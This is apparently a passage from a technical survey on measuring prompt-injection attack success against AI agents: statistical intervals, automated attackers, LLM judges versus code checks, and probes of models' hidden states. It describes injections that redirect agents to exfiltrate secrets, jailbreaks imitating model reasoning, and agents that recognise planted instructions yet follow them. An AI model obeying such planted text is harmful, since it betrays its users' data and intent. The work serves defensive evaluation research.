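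Researchers who can do only 1,000 runs therefore have to choose between testing more scenarios and repeating each one more often. Running 1,000 scenarios once each gives the best estimate of the average success rate, while running 50 scenarios 20 times each shows which ones are vulnerable and how quickly success grows with repeated attempts. The second design still has only 50 scenarios, and counting repeated runs as separate observations would make its result look more precise than it is. To avoid this, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, treats repeated runs of one question as a group.

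### Why confidence intervals come out too narrow

A 95% confidence interval should show how much a rate might change if somebody repeated the study. The usual formula is

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

where n is the number of independent attempts. The Arena's narrow interval for tool-calling agents, 4.82% ± 0.14 points, corresponds to roughly 90,000 independent attempts.

The real attempts weren't independent. Attempts in one scenario share a user task, an injection point and an attacker goal, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Attempts by one person share that person's skill and favourite tricks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a correction from the social sciences called clustered standard errors. It adds a term for every pair of results in the same group:

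SE²(clustered) = SE²(usual) + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, s̄ is the overall success rate, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different attempts within a group. If results within a group are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. If they always agree, each group counts as a single observation, however many attempts it contains.

The correction could be large for the Arena. If the tool-calling attempts cover 18 scenarios whose true success rates have a standard deviation of two percentage points, the standard error of the average is about 2/√18, or 0.47 points. The interval is then roughly ±0.9 points instead of ±0.14, and more attempts on the same scenarios wouldn't narrow it.

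That wider interval is for readers who want to know about tool-calling agents in general. A reader interested only in those 18 scenarios can ignore differences between scenarios but not between participants, because a few dozen people made most of the attempts.

Scripted benchmarks have the same problem because they reuse each attacker goal with several user tasks. A common remedy is the bootstrap, which simulates repeating a study by drawing new samples at random from its results. To account for this grouping, researchers draw whole groups, such as all attempts that share an attacker goal, instead of single attempts. *Decision Hijacking* (2026), a study based on InjecAgent's attacks, did this for attacker goals and user contexts at the same time, with 10,000 simulated repeats.

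The bootstrap doesn't give a useful interval when no attack succeeds. In an AgentDojo experiment, *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) compared fresh agents with agents that had built up a long history. The history raised the attack success rate against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 35.1 percentage points (interval 30.6 to 39.5). No attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in either condition, so every simulated repeat also gave zero, and the researchers rightly didn't present this as a precise result.

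Many agent tests have fewer than 100 cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that standard confidence intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, even after the correction for groups. A Bayesian method that models the groups explicitly did better. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, also favour explicit models, which can estimate each test item's difficulty and how much of the variation comes from each source.

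Even a carefully computed interval around an attack success rate covers only the kinds of variation that the researchers included. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) simulated new runs of its automated attackers and new draws of test items, but kept the same three attackers. Its intervals therefore show the range of results that might occur if those three attackers were run again, and a stronger attacker could get a result well outside that range.

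### Many attacks or one attack many times

Developers often collect the attacks that beat a model and retrain the model to resist them. *PIPETTE*, from November 2026, found that a larger collection may not produce a more robust model. The researchers used two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which learn to write attacks by reinforcement learning. Both attacked Qwen3-4B on the 560 cases of AgentDyn. PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the cases and collected 7,132 successful texts, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and collected 4,282.

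The researchers did the same with Llama-3.1-8B, and the gap between the two attackers was smaller. They then retrained copies of each model on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or supervised training, in which the model learns to copy correct behaviour. They tested every copy on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks it hadn't seen in training. The table shows the number of cases in which the most successful attack worked.

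| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 (25.0%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 8 of 40 (20.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |

PISmith's larger collections produced the weaker model in three of the four comparisons, but two of those three differ by only one or two cases, which could easily be chance, and even 19 against 11 is not conclusive with 40 cases. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the team chose these 40 because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates are probably higher than on a random selection. The results don't establish that more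 attacks make a model worse. But PISmith's collection didn't produce a clearly stronger model, as it should have if its 2,850 extra texts against Qwen3-4B had taught the model much.

The researchers think both attackers found a few strategies that worked and kept rewording them. Both have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that RL-Hammer could satisfy its variety features by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

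To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful text redirected the agent, then used software to condense these descriptions into a short list of recurring strategies. Another model rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from outside the collection. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's score stopped improving after the first two of nine stages, although its collection kept growing. PIPETTE's own attacker earns a reward for successful attacks that the known strategies don't explain, and its score reached about 0.60.

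This is good evidence that the two older attackers repeated themselves. It is weaker evidence that PIPETTE's attacker covers most possible strategies, because the outside attacks all came from one method and that attacker had trained on the same kind of score.

Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful Arena attacks for near-identical texts that worked in at least three scenarios. They found five groups containing 117 texts in total, including the 63 built on one simulation template. Four of the groups each came from a single person. The search would have missed repeats within one scenario and the same idea in different words. The researchers say it's unclear how to correct for participants who keep using one strategy, so they left the data as it was.

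## How success is decided: programmatic checks, LLM judges and human review

An attack success rate summarizes hundreds or thousands of verdicts on whether an attack worked. Code, a language model or a person can give those verdicts, and the three often disagree because they use different evidence and definitions of success. In one audit, an LLM judge counted more than three times as many successful attacks on GPT-5 as code did.

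### What each scorer can detect

In the mail case, a programmatic check that looks for a sent message with the budget attached returns the same result every time, but it detects only the kinds of success its author anticipated. If the agent pastes the figures into the body of a message, or opens the file to anyone with a link, the attacker gets the budget and the check records the attack as failed.

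A check can also raise a false alarm, because harmless work sometimes leaves the same traces as an attack. INFUSE's checks look for evidence such as stolen files or changed credentials. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 runs on which these checks and an LLM judge disagreed. When only the checks reported a successful attack, they had usually matched something the agent would have done anyway, such as writing a file or contacting a web address.

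An LLM judge can detect a harm that nobody listed in advance. It can also assess whether the agent's answer hides its actions, which is hard to check in code because a summary that omits an action can be worded in so many ways. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena used a judge for this part of its scoring.

An LLM judge's verdicts are less stable than a programmatic check's. When Nguyen and colleagues had their judge, GPT-4o-mini, assess 388 runs a second time, it repeated its first verdict on only 90.2% of them. A judge may also read text written by an attacker, which can mislead it.

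Many judges give a score, so someone has to choose the score that counts as a successful attack. The Arena's organisers didn't tune their threshold. Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts and had a success rate of 0.5%, but a different threshold could put that rate anywhere between zero and about 2%. The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro depends less on the threshold. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, so its rate would stay above Claude's maximum unless fewer than about one in eight of those attempts passed.

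Human reviewers can do everything an LLM judge does and can also notice when the definition of success leaves something out, but they are slow. INFUSE's human annotators labelled 219 of its more than 41,000 attack runs.

### A judge that reported too many successes

Precision and recall describe a scorer's mistakes. Precision is the share of the attacks it marks as successful that actually succeeded, so low precision means many false alarms. Recall is the share of successful attacks that it marks as successful, so low recall means many misses. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, so it doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses.

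Hofer and colleagues measured all three for the GPT-5-mini judge that guided their automated search. They compared its verdicts with those of AgentDojo's programmatic checks, which they treated as correct.

| Target of the attacks | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.3% | 100% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5 | 29.4% | 100% | 85.9% |

The judge and the checks reported very different numbers of successes for GPT-5, even though the accuracy column suggests that the judge worked much better on that model. Both numbers can be calculated from the three figures for GPT-5.

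Let s be the share of attacks that succeeded according to the checks. With 100% recall, the judge missed none of them, so all its mistakes were false alarms. It was wrong on 100% − 85.9% = 14.1% of attacks, and precision is the real successes divided by everything it marked as a success:

s / (s + 0.141) = 0.294

This gives s = 0.059. The checks therefore found success in about 5.9% of attacks, and the judge reported 5.9% + 14.1% = 20.0%. The same calculation for Qwen3-4B gives 51.4% by the checks and 98.3% by the judge. In whole numbers, 100 attacks on each model would divide roughly like this:

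| | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real success, marked as success | 51 | 6 |
| Real failure, marked as success | 47 | 14 |
| Real failure, marked as failure | 2 | 80 |
| Real success, marked as failure | 0 | 0 |

High accuracy hides the problem on GPT-5 because nearly all the attacks failed. A judge that always answered "failed" would have been right 94.1% of the time, compared with 85.9% for the real judge, while reporting a success rate of zero.

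Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this. It compares how often two scorers agree with how often they would agree by chance if each gave the same number of "success" verdicts but assigned them at random:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On GPT-5, where chance agreement would be about 76.5%, kappa is about 0.40. On Qwen3-4B it is about 0.04, because the judge marks 98% of attacks as successful and so hardly distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones.

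The judge did somewhat better on GPT-5, even after accounting for the number of failed attacks. It wrongly counted about 15% of the failed attacks on GPT-5 as successful, compared with about 96% on Qwen3-4B, probably because the attacks failed in different ways. GPT-5 mostly ignored the planted text or asked a question, so the attack looked like a failure from the start. Qwen3-4B presumably often accepted the attacker's request but didn't manage to carry it out.

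That difference matters because the judge and the checks measured different things. The judge read only the agent's first response and scored it from 1 to 10. It was instructed to give high scores for clear intent and partial progress, even when the agent had only promised to act. The checks inspected the environment after the agent had finished. If the mail assistant replied "I'll send that now" and then used the wrong address, the judge would report a success and the check a failure, and each would be correct by its own definition. WASP deliberately measures a similar gap by scoring diversion and completion separately.

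The 29.4% precision is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5-mini can't tell whether an attack succeeded. A fairer test would have given it the complete run and asked whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal. The result is good evidence that when a judge sees only the beginning of a run, the success rate it reports can't be used as the rate of completed attacks.

The search may also have made the judge look worse. If the audit used texts from the search, they had already been selected because they scored well with the judge. Hofer and colleagues took their published success rates from the programmatic checks, so the judge's false alarms didn't inflate them. They think a better judge could have produced stronger attacks by directing the search towards texts that really worked, so their rates of about 5% on GPT-5 may be too low.

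### Judges compared with people

A judge can also err in the other direction. INFUSE's average success rates, 19.6% by the judge and 15.4% by the checks, understate how often the two disagree, because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out. Nguyen and colleagues list 3,367 runs in which only the judge reported success, 1,022 in which only the checks did, 5,206 in which both did and 31,030 in which neither did. These counts add up to 40,625, about 1,200 fewer than the paper's stated total, but they match its 10.8% disagreement rate.

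When only the judge recorded a success, the agent had usually partly complied, adopting the attacker's goal or starting to work on it without producing the result the code checked for. INFUSE's judge read the whole run, but its definition of success was still broader than the code's, because it counted any action or decision that the planted text had influenced.

To test the judge against people, three annotators labelled 219 runs without seeing its verdicts, with at least two annotators per run. They used the same broad definition as the judge and agreed with each other well (κ = 0.85). The judge agreed with their consensus much less (κ = 0.53). It missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the annotators found that the agent had complied, a recall of 60.0%, and its precision was 70.6%.

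These figures are probably worse than the judge's average performance. The researchers chose 119 of the runs at random and the other 100 because three LLM judges had disagreed about them, so nearly half the sample is difficult cases. Correcting the 19.6% would require weighting the two groups by how common such cases are in the full benchmark.

The 19.6% figure could be too low or too high. In the human sample, GPT-4o-mini labelled 23.7% of runs as successes and the annotators labelled 27.9%, which suggests that 19.6% is too low. On another 2,996 runs, GPT-4o-mini labelled 19.5% as successes, while a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 17.6%. The vote agreed with the human consensus (κ = 0.92) far better than GPT-4o-mini alone did, so its lower rate suggests that 19.6% is slightly too high.

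An LLM judge can agree closely with people on agent runs. In *SYNCHAIN*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people check 100 runs of computer-use agents. The runs were drawn at random within each combination of agent software and defence, without regard to outcome. The reviewers read the task, the log, the final response and the files the agent had produced, but did not see the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 96 runs (κ = 0.911), 32 successes and 64 failures. In the other four, the judge reported a success and the reviewers a failure. The judge's precision was 32 out of 36, or 88.9%, and it caught every success the reviewers found.

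| Judge | Compared with | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofer and colleagues, attacks on Qwen3-4B | Checks on the final state | 52.3% | 100% | 0.04 |
| Hofer and colleagues, attacks on GPT-5 | Checks on the final state | 29.4% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, one judge | People | 70.6% | 60.0% | 0.53 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, majority of three | People | 93.0% | 95.2% | 0.92 |
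| Zhang and colleagues | People | 88.9% | 100% | 0.91 |

The SYNCHAIN audit is encouraging, but it included only 32 real successes, so a judge that generally misses up to about 9% of successes could still have found all of them by luck. Zhang and colleagues also report a statistical test that found no significant bias towards either kind of mistake (p = 0.125). But the test had only four disagreements, all in the same direction, and 0.125 is the lowest p-value it can give for four, so it could not have detected a bias. The paper prints the judge's instructions for deciding whether the agent had completed the user's task, but not those for deciding whether the attack had succeeded.

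Even a judge this good would be less reliable on a more resistant agent. Its reported rate depends on the true rate, its recall and its false alarm rate, which is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successful:

reported rate = recall × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

In the audit, the judge wrongly marked four of 68 failed attacks as successes, a false-alarm rate of 5.9%. About a third of all the attacks had succeeded, so these errors raised the reported success rate only from 32% to 36%. If the same judge scored attacks on GPT-5, where the true success rate was also about 5.9%, it would report about 11.4%, and nearly half of the reported successes would be false. At a true rate of 0.5%, it would report about 6.4%, almost 13 times the true rate.

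Judges are therefore least reliable on the agents that best resist attack, and auditing a judge on an easily attacked agent doesn't show how precise it will be on a resistant one. The judge's false alarm rate may also differ between agents, as it did between Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.

### When false alarms accumulate

The audit most critical of LLM judges comes from research on jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) tested four judges on outputs from four open-weight models under jailbreak attack. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request) and counted 3 or more as harmful. On a subset of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

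A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. On one model's outputs, one of the judges, JailJudge, scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%.

The paper reports 1,437 harmful outputs and 5,205 harmless ones, and gives these as 78% and 22% of the total. The percentages are almost certainly swapped, because 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The paper also reports that the number of outputs falls with each level from 1 to 5, so the three harmful levels can't make up more than 60% of the total.

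The mistake affects how to read the study because the researchers labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had marked as harmful. If 22% of these outputs were harmful, StrongREJECT was wrong about nearly four in five of them. If the figure were 78%, it would have been a fairly good judge.

Labelling only flagged outputs saved a lot of work, since most attacks end in an obvious refusal. But the sample therefore contains none of the harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed, so it measures false alarms much better than misses. It also leaves out most of the easy refusals, which the four judges would probably have handled well, so their accuracy on everything an attack produces should be well above chance.

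The near-chance result doesn't carry over directly to agents, because people can often dispute whether a paragraph is harmful but usually not whether an agent sent an email. False alarms can still inflate some success rates for attacks on agents in the same way, because the inflation comes from repeated attempts.

The jailbreak attack Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any response. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless responses. Among the attacks compared on one model, Best-of-N went from the highest success rate to the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

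When a judge scores a test that reports success within N attempts, its false alarms accumulate. If the judge has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each attempt, and the alarms are independent, 100 attempts will produce at least one false alarm in 63% of scenarios, even if the agent never does anything wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each case rather than stopping at the first. For an agent test, it is simpler to confirm the flagged attempt with code or a human reader.

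Some attacks also use a judge's score to choose the next text to try, as TAP does. The search can then find texts that exploit the judge's mistakes without affecting the target any more than earlier texts did. Using one scorer for the search and a different one to measure the result, as Hofer and colleagues did, keeps those mistakes out of the final success rate.

The jailbreak researchers correct their success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. The correction is exact if the judge misses no successes. In the audit by Hofer and colleagues, multiplying GPT-5's judged success rate of 20.0% by the judge's precision of 0.294 gives 5.9%, the rate that the checks found. If the judge misses some successes, the result must also be divided by the judge's recall. The precision has to be measured on the same target model. Using the judge's precision on Qwen3-4B would give about 10%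 for GPT-5, nearly double the correct rate.

### Rankings that change with the scorer

In INFUSE, the models' ranking depends on whether the judge or the code does the scoring. If a scorer made the same mistakes on every model, the rates would be wrong but their order would usually be right. The table ranks some of INFUSE's 19 models from the most vulnerable (1st) to the least (19th), first by the judge's figures and then by the code's.

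| Model | Success by judge | Rank | Success by code | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.9% | 3rd | 16.2% | 7th |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 4th | 25.8% | 3rd |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16.8% | 13th | 7.5% | 17th |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 15th | 19.6% | 4th |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 19th | 11.4% | 13th |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-3.5-Turbo according to the judge, but according to the code, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more than twice as often. The judge's figures also show attacks succeeding half as often on GPT-5.4 as on GPT-5, while the code's figures show about three-quarters as often. The evidence that GPT-5.4 resists attacks much better than GPT-5 therefore depends largely on the judge.

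Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-3.5-Turbo look more vulnerable under the LLM judge than under the programmatic check, probably because they're weak agents. Each completed only 17.5% of the user's tasks when there was no attack. A weak agent may start on the attacker's request and get stuck, which the judge counts as a successful attack but the programmatic check doesn't.

GPT-5.4's results are harder to explain. The judge may have missed cases where the agent quietly carried out a planted instruction as part of its work, since it missed 40% of such cases in the human sample. Or GPT-5.4's ordinary work may have left traces that the code wrongly counted as an attack. Nguyen and colleagues don't report which error was more common for this model, but a human review of a few dozen of its disputed runs would probably show which.

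The definition of success seems to affect model rankings more than the choice of LLM judge does. In INFUSE, the rankings from three LLM judges had correlations of 0.917 to 0.945, where 1 would mean identical order. In the main results, the correlation between the judge's ranking and the code's ranking was lower, at about 0.78, though it covers a slightly different set of models.

Small differences between models can still depend on the judge. Compared with the other two judges, GPT-4o-mini was 2.4 percentage points more lenient towards models from its own family. This difference is much smaller than the gap between the most and least vulnerable models, but it could change the ranking of models with similar scores, such as GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are tied at 8.4%.

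Rankings of attacks can look more stable than the evidence justifies. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, used GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to score direct injections against customer service agents, based on each agent's first reply. The two judges' rankings of five families of attack had a correlation of 0.90, meaning that they differed only in the order of two adjacent families. A second analysis, adjusted for differences between models and services, puts the families in the same order under both judges. This match isn't independent evidence, because the analysis uses a statistical model in which changing the judge shifts every family's score in the same direction, so it could not have produced two different orders.

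### Checking a judge before relying on it

Using several judges is a common safeguard, and the majority vote in INFUSE did much better than GPT-4o-mini alone. But the human-reviewed sample exaggerates the improvement because it included runs chosen because the three judges disagreed. When three judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is outvoted, so these runs include many mistakes that a vote can correct. Choosing them also leaves fewer runs in which all three judges make the same mistake, which a vote can't correct.

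Shared mistakes are common in other settings. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote will be right about 90% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when they always make the same mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested juries on datasets of text comparisons. On one dataset, five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because its mistakes were almost perfectly correlated. Mixing judges from different model families didn't make the mistakes independent either. In the jailbreak study, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on verdicts that contradicted the human labels.

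A newer judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues found no significant improvement between successive releases of the MiniMax model, and no judge was best on all four of their datasets. The strongest MiniMax release on one dataset still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers showed it the same two answers in the opposite order. The judges were choosing between texts, so the figures don't apply directly to agents, but the same checks would be easy to run on an injection judge.

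Evaluators must also decide what to do when a judge gives no usable verdict. In Zhang's study, the judge, Claude Opus 4.1, refused to score some replies to attacks that disguised their wording, even when the agent had declined. The missing scores were concentrated in one family of attack, so dropping them could distort the comparison between families. The paper says in one place that a person filled them in and in another that the main analysis left them out.

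A hidden fallback rule can also have a large effect. When Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, measured accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. But their software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict, and it didn't log how often that happened, so they don't claim that the debate itself caused the improvement. In an injection test, software that records "attack failed" after an unreadable verdict would lower the measured attack success rate without anyone noticing.

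Zhang recommends publishing how well the judges agree, how the results change with the pass threshold, and how the judge's verdicts compare with people's on a small sample. The choice of sample matters most when few attacks succeed. A random sample of 100 attacks on GPT-5 would contain about six successes, too few to measure recall. Reviewers can add runs that the judge flagged or that several judges disagreed on, as long as they record how they chose those runs and weight the results accordingly.

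Reviewers also need to read runs that the judge marked as failures, because any successes it missed will be among them. Suppose they read 100 such runs, chosen at random, and find no real successes. The judge could still be missing successes in up to about 3% of the runs it marks as failures. If an agent's reported success rate is 20%, that would be a small correction. If the reported rate is 0.5%, the missed successes could outnumber the reported ones six to one, so reviewers would need to read thousands of runs to show that the rate is really that low.

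## Studies of what happens inside open-weight models

An attack success rate measures how often an agent followed planted text, but not why. The model may have treated the text as a request from its user, or it may have detected something suspicious and followed the text anyway. Researchers can investigate this in open-weight models because they can read the numbers a model computes before it produces an answer.

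At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b)

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the hidden state, and σ is a function that maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. To build a probe for planted text, researchers collect hidden states from inputs with and without an attack. They then adjust the weights w and the constant b, but not the language model, until the probe gives higher values to the inputs that contain an attack.

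The main danger is that a probe can learn a feature that merely accompanies the one the researchers care about. If every malicious email in the mail case were longer than every harmless one, a probe could score perfectly using length alone but miss a short attack. Hidden states contain thousands of numbers, so a probe could pick up many such features. Even when a probe detects the intended property, this shows only that the information is present in the hidden state, not that the model uses it when choosing an action.

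### Which role the model assigns to a text

Ye and colleagues investigated whether models identify the source of a text by its role marker or by its style. In ordinary conversations, text under the user marker almost always sounds like a user, so a probe could learn either feature. The researchers therefore placed each of 250 passages of web text under five markers, for system instructions, user messages, the model's reasoning, its answers and tool output. The words were identical in all five versions, so the probe could learn only the effect of the marker. Filler text prevented the probe from using the passage's position to infer the role.

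For each token, the probe gives a probability for each role. The researchers call the probability of the user role "Userness" and name the others the same way. They accepted a probe only if it worked on new web text and identified the roles in ordinary, correctly marked conversations, which it had never seen in training.

The researchers first tried the probe on a conversation in which gpt-oss-20b gave advice about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning scored 85% on average for the reasoning role, and 83% without any markers. When they put the whole conversation under the user marker, the reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role and only 2% for the user role.

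The larger test used 200 conversations and four open-weight models. Under the correct marker, messages from real users had an average Userness of 84% to 99.7%, depending on the model. Under the tool marker, their Userness was still 76% to 88%, and their score for the tool role never reached 20%. The marker had some effect, lowering Userness on gpt-oss-20b from 99.7% to 87.6%, but style mattered far more. These messages weren't attacks, so the test measured how models represent user-like text in the wrong place, not whether they obey it.

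To study obedience, Ye and colleagues gave an agent built on gpt-oss-20b access to a command line and asked it to summarise a Wikipedia article. They had planted in the page a command to upload a file of secrets. They surrounded this fixed command with one of 212 templates, which differed in formatting and in what they implied about the text's source. They sampled 1,000 combinations of template and article, measured the average Userness of the command alone, and recorded whether the agent uploaded the file. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the lowest band of Userness and 70% in the highest.

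Userness also predicted success among templates that declared the same role. In a logistic regression that controlled for declared role, the coefficient for Userness was 6.01, with a standard error of 1.30 that accounts for repeated use of the same template. A rise of ten percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.4.

The 1,000 attempts use only one command, one model and ten articles, with an average of about five attempts per template. The 2% and 70% figures apply to this agent and this mix of templates, and might be quite different with another command.

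The researchers found a similar relationship in a jailbreak experiment, where the attacker's text imitated the model's own reasoning. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest band of the reasoning score to 90% in the highest. Half of these attempts used a reworded text that kept the argument but dropped the imitation. Rewording cut the average success rate from 61% to 10% across the six models in the experiment, some of which were closed.

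### From prediction to cause

The exfiltration experiment indicates that Userness, measured before the agent writes anything, predicts whether the attack will succeed. It also indicates that changing only the wording around a command changes both the command's Userness and its success rate.

Ye and colleagues argue that role confusion is the mechanism behind prompt injection. Their experiments don't establish this, because an injection's wording could affect its success in another way. A template that imitates a user's message might raise Userness and also look less like the attacks that developers have trained the model to refuse. If only the second effect made injections more successful, Userness would still predict success without contributing to it. The jailbreak experiment has the same weakness, since its rewording could have changed more than the apparent role.

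A more direct test is to alter the hidden state and leave the text alone. *CounterSteer* (2026) describes a test that does this by steering, which means pushing the hidden state in a chosen direction while the model runs. On gpt-oss-20b, steering along the user-role direction changed the attack success rate, as Ye and colleagues' explanation predicts. On Qwen3-30B, steering along that direction with matching strength didn't change the rate, but steering along a different direction, tied to whether the model follows injections, did.

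Ye and colleagues had tested a Qwen3 model of the same size, in which user messages under the tool marker still had a Userness of 76%. So a model can apparently represent text as having the wrong role without this affecting its behavior much.

*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports patching experiments, which copy part of a hidden state from one run into another. In a Qwen model, copying only the component along a role direction produced large changes in which tool the agent chose. But the two runs also called for different tools, so the copied component may have carried information about the tool as well as the role. The paper acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of role.

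Role confusion therefore probably helps prompt injections succeed in some models, and the evidence for this is strongest in gpt-oss-20b. However, the evidence suggests that role confusion is not the explanation in every model.

### Exposure without resistance

An agent can read planted text without recognising it as an attack, or recognise the attack and still follow its instructions. Studies of hidden states need to distinguish between reading the text, recognising the attack and following the instructions, because a probe that detects one of these may detect another poorly.

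In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect exposure, which they defined as planted text in the latest tool result. They ran eight open-weight models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, through AgentDojo with six attack templates and four versions of the agent's instructions. They read the hidden state just before the model began to write each turn.

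The researchers measured the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counting as half. If two malicious emails score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the malicious email scores higher in three of the four possible malicious-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

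AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or on how common attacks are. This makes it convenient for comparing probes but a poor predictor of how well a probe would perform in use. As with LLM judges, even a low false alarm rate can make most of a probe's alerts false when attacks are rare.

Dong and colleagues trained each probe on two of AgentDojo's environments, two attack templates and two sets of instructions, then tested it on combinations in which all three were new. The probes' AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 for all eight models, whereas random directions in the hidden state averaged 0.46 to 0.59.

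The test was less demanding than it appears because two of the four new attack templates reuse most of the wording of a training template. The researchers also report the layer that did best on the test data, which favours the probe. A further test on cases from outside AgentDojo gave 0.965 for Qwen3-8B, but about 70% of those cases came from AgentDyn, whose published attacks use AgentDojo's standard template.

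It is also unclear how much can be learned about the agent itself from this result. When the researchers passed other models' transcripts through Qwen3-8B, its probe detected exposure about as well as each model's own probe. Two models not yet trained as assistants gave 0.964 and 0.945. Both results suggest that the signal comes largely from the text, which any competent language model would represent in some way.

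The study includes an audit of what Qwen3-8B did after exposure to planted text. It covers 634 turns in which the text was present and the probe had detected it, all from settings where attacks worked especially well. GPT-5.4, acting as an LLM judge, read Qwen3-8B's written reasoning and action for each turn.

| What the judge found | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning didn't consider the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
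| The reasoning recognised the risk, but no effective defence followed | 298 | 47.0% |
| The reasoning rejected the attack and the action was safe | 140 | 22.1% |

The 47.0% covers every turn in which the model recognised the risk but failed to defend itself effectively, whether or not it took a step towards the attacker's goal. It is therefore not the share of turns in which the model knowingly carried out an attack. Of the 140 turns with a proper defence, 92.9% came from runs in which the attack eventually failed, and these turns made up 47.8% of all audited turns from such runs. That implies about 272 turns from failed attacks, of which roughly 142 had no proper defence. Those 142 turns are about 29% of the turns in the first two rows.

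The audit still shows that a model can recognize an injection and comply with it. Dong and colleagues also trained probes on Qwen3-8B to detect either exposure to an injection or its eventual success. On new data, the probes detected exposure better, with AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976, compared with 0.825 to 0.891 for success.

The researchers then had their software start the model's reasoning with a short warning about the tool result whenever the probe detected exposure. In difficult AgentDojo settings, this cut attack success on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. Adding the warning at every turn cut it to 3.6%, so the protection comes mostly from the warning. The probe helped preserve performance on ordinary tasks. The agent completed 69.1% of them when the probe triggered the warning, compared with 54.3% when the warning appeared at every turn.

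### Five signals on the same attacks

Dong and colleagues' probe is one of several proposed methods for detecting injections from a model's internal state. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) of the security company Operant AI compared five of these methods on the same inputs. They used two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, with 2,000 attacks for each and 1,000 harmless inputs in the same format.

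PIShield is a probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to tell whether the input contains an injection. J-lens, a method from Anthropic, translates hidden states into words the model might be about to use. Gupta and Tembey trained a probe to look for attack-related concepts among those words. Attention Tracker uses attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Its score rises when certain parts of the model shift attention from the user's task to the outside text. The other two methods are a role probe in the style of Ye and colleagues and the exposure probe from Dong and colleagues.

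The researchers divided the attacks by whether the model's response followed the planted instruction. For each method, they calculated one AUROC comparing successful attacks with harmless inputs and another comparing failed attacks with the same harmless inputs.

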